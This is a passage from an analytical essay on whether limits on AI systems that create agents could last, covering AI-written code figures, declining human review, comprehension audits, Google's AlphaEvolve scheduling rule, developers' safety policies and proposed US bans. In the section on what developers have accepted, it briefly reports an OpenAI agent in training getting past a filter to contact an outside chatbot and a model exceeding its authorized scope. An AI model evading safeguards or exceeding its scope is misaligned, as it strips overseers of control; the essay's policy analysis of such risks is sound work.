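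One commenter pointed out that people can remain technically in the loop without making much difference. The commenter also doubted that anyone could enforce Byrnes's exemption for narrow AI agents, because a company with a valuable system would insist that each upgrade was still narrow. Byrnes answered that he was only comparing the difficulty of two coordination problems, and accepted that the comparison is moot if both are impossible.

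Byrnes is right that competitive pressure doesn't apply only to oracles. But the pressure grows with the burden a limit puts on developers, so a less burdensome limit is more likely to last.

### The price of giving up AI-written code

The plain ban would be especially burdensome for the companies that build AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that each put the share at 75 percent or more. To produce the same amount of code without AI, people would have to write at least four times as much as they do now.

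These are the companies' own figures, and all three sell AI. The share of code generated by AI is also a poor measure of the code's value. Pichai now calls the 75 percent figure "meaningless" because AI influences all the code Google works on, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The share may be lower elsewhere. In a survey by the software company Sonar, cited by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.

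Pichai prefers to measure results. In the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, he said, engineers submitted 30 percent more changes to the code and reversed about a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI, or whether it will last.

Independent evidence suggests a smaller benefit than the share of code implies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work on a task alone. With all these tools in use, commits, or recorded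 changes to the code, rose by 180 percent, while projects rose by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent.

If a ban only returned these developers to their original output, their commits would fall by about 64 percent but their releases by about 23 percent. The loss to users may be even smaller, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use across four large app marketplaces.

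They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and launching apps. Their estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for scarce human effort. A simple version with a single stage and equal weights is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort. The exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With X and H both at 1, output is 1. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to about 1.26, because people still have to do their part. But halving the code lowers output to about 0.61.

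A ban could reduce output by more than AI had raised it, because programmers who have relied on AI for years may write less code by hand than they used to, and output falls quickly once code is the scarce input. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the code less well and were worse at debugging it.

The study covers little of the software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly. A release may also contain more than it used to. Still, the study makes Gwern's economic argument more specific. Human review is one of the steps that slow releases, so once AI writes the code, a company that wants to release faster gains most by reviewing less.

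### Whether human review keeps up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the program. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

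The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people did not review less in total, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

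He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. When people reviewed AI-written changes, merging took about 20 percent longer after the first review than it did for comparable changes. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects that surface later, and that the company was unusually favourable to AI. For agent construction, what matters is whether a reviewer would notice a change that starts an agent, since nobody would have a reason to undo the change if the agent worked well.

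Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

These findings are a problem for any proposal that depends on people checking plans. The delay in the table applies only if someone actually checks them. A company under pressure can keep the rule but shorten the delay by approving plans without reading them, which removes the protection without changing the paperwork.

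Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to detect this. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. If those people do not understand an important part, they have to stop developing it, and the company has to pause any release that depends on it until they understand it.

Auditors need only a sample to find a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the work would fail, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability

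1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 25 percent, 17 audits find a failure 99 percent of the time. But if one piece of work in a thousand builds an agent unnoticed, 17 random audits have less than a 2 percent chance of including such a piece. Auditors would have to choose the riskiest work instead, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend when failures are rare. Nobody in the industry can explain why a trained model behaves as it does, so the audits do not require an explanation. A team could therefore pass while building an agent whose behaviour it cannot predict.

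### A readable rule in Google's data centres

Limits do not always make the product worse. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to improve how its data centres assign computing jobs to machines. A good assignment leaves less stranded capacity, such as idle processors on a machine that has run out of memory.

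AlphaEvolve found a rule short enough to print on one line. Let *x* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *y* the share of its free memory. The job goes to the available machine with the highest score, where

score = −(*x* + *y* + *x*/*y* + *y*/*x*).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they equal 2 only when *x* = *y*, so the rule favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly. A machine with *x* and *y* both at 0.25 scores −2.5, while one with *x* at 0.5 and *y* at 0.125 scores about −4.9, because the job would use up that machine's processors much faster than its memory.

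Google's engineers chose this rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have learned how to assign the jobs. They reported that the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. By May 2025 Google had used it for more than a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. That figure measures the improvement over Google's earlier rule, so it does not show how much better the new rule performed than the neural network.

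By Google's account, requiring a readable artifact did not reduce capability in this case and may have increased it. Even the plain ban would have made little difference to using the rule, because the rule is a fixed formula, much like the one in Plan C's program, and an engineer could have typed it in by hand. The ban would have had a larger effect on the search that found the rule, which relied on a capable agent that wrote and ran many programs.

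Scheduling is an unusually good case for a fixed formula. Google had records of past workloads and a simulator that could score each candidate formula, and its existing scheduler had already ruled out machines that couldn't run the job. A shop has no such simulator for its customers. The example shows that a learned policy doesn't always beat a simple rule, but it is little evidence of how often the simple rule wins.

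### What developers have accepted

Developers' recent decisions suggest that they accept limits after a scare and loosen them when they worry about competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

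In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

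A model without tools can only return text, so OpenAI's pause resembled a temporary switch from agents to what Karnofsky calls tools. It shows that a leading developer will make a large sacrifice, at least for a while, after seeing its own systems misbehave. The pause did not limit plans, since a model without tools can still recommend Plan D.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. It includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then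 build advanced AI first.

In everyday practice, developers are giving AI systems more autonomy. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning they did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who placed the company on the third step of a scale of AI adoption and described it as "pushing toward 4". On the fourth step, Claude starts most agents, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. A company with that ambition is unlikely to adopt a general ban on AI systems that create agents.

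### Rules on AI systems that create other AI systems

In 2024, a consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called for something close to such a ban. It said AI systems should copy or improve themselves only with explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless if the person does not understand what they are approving. In Plan D, for example, the manager approves the plan and a programmer assists, but neither knows what the finished program will do.

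US legislators have proposed binding rules. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the act would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity, and would restrict systems that could help create such AI. It would also pause work on advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department had enough staff and set safety rules.

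Both versions of the act went to committee, and neither chamber has passed it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. The Standard reports that an executive order from the Trump administration rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

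These proposals would barely affect the shop, because Plan D's program need not improve itself and a programmer could write it without training a large model. They are aimed at a much more dangerous case, in which a planner at an AI company recommends building its own successor. Even there, the rules would be hard to define. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models, sped up one of the main calculations in those models by 23 percent and shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A ban on self-improvement might forbid this because AlphaEvolve helped improve the models it runs on, but a ban on building agents would allow it because the output was faster code.

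### Routes to adoption

Developers could apply a limit only where the stakes are high. If a planner receives 10,000 requests a day and each plan takes an hour to check, checking every plan takes 10,000 hours a day. Checking only the one plan in a hundred with the highest stakes takes 100 hours, which a team of 13 could manage. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

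Developers could not exempt ordinary requests by sorting the requests themselves, because "keep the shelves full" sounds harmless and can still lead to Plan D. They would have to sort the finished plans, and the search would again favour plans wrongly classed as harmless. The exemption would also ease the burden for nearly everyone except companies doing AI research. That is probably the area where building an agent could do the most damage, but it is also where AI companies gain most from speed.

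Limits within narrow fields are much easier to introduce. Google needed no law or agreement to choose a readable scheduling rule, because the rule was better for its own purposes. Developers may make similar choices wherever they can score results automatically and mistakes are expensive, as in chip design or the control of machinery. Each success would also give engineers practice with proofs, tests and readable designs. But a company that uses fixed rules in its data centres can still run unrestricted agents in its research department, so this approach leaves general-purpose planners mostly unrestricted.

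Rules that bind all competitors would ease the pressure to race, because if every developer has to wait 60 days, none loses ground to another by waiting. Some pressure would still come from users, who, as Gwern argues, want a task done rather than good instructions for doing it. A national law also would not bind developers in other countries, which is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause.

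Inspectors must also be able to check whether developers follow such rules. They can fairly easily verify a threshold on computing power or a waiting period, but neither depends on what a plan contains. To enforce a rule against plans that build agents, inspectors would have to read the plans and recognize agents in them, which is difficult. A more practical rule might require developers to record who checked each program before it ran and to let auditors question those people. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside evaluators, who could do this if they had enough access.

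Companies will probably adopt narrow limits first because they can profit from them, and they may adopt limits on high-stakes requests after further accidents. Neither kind of limit would have helped Anthropic keep its pledge in February, because the company was unwilling to stop while its competitors continued. Only a rule that also stopped the competitors would have addressed that concern.
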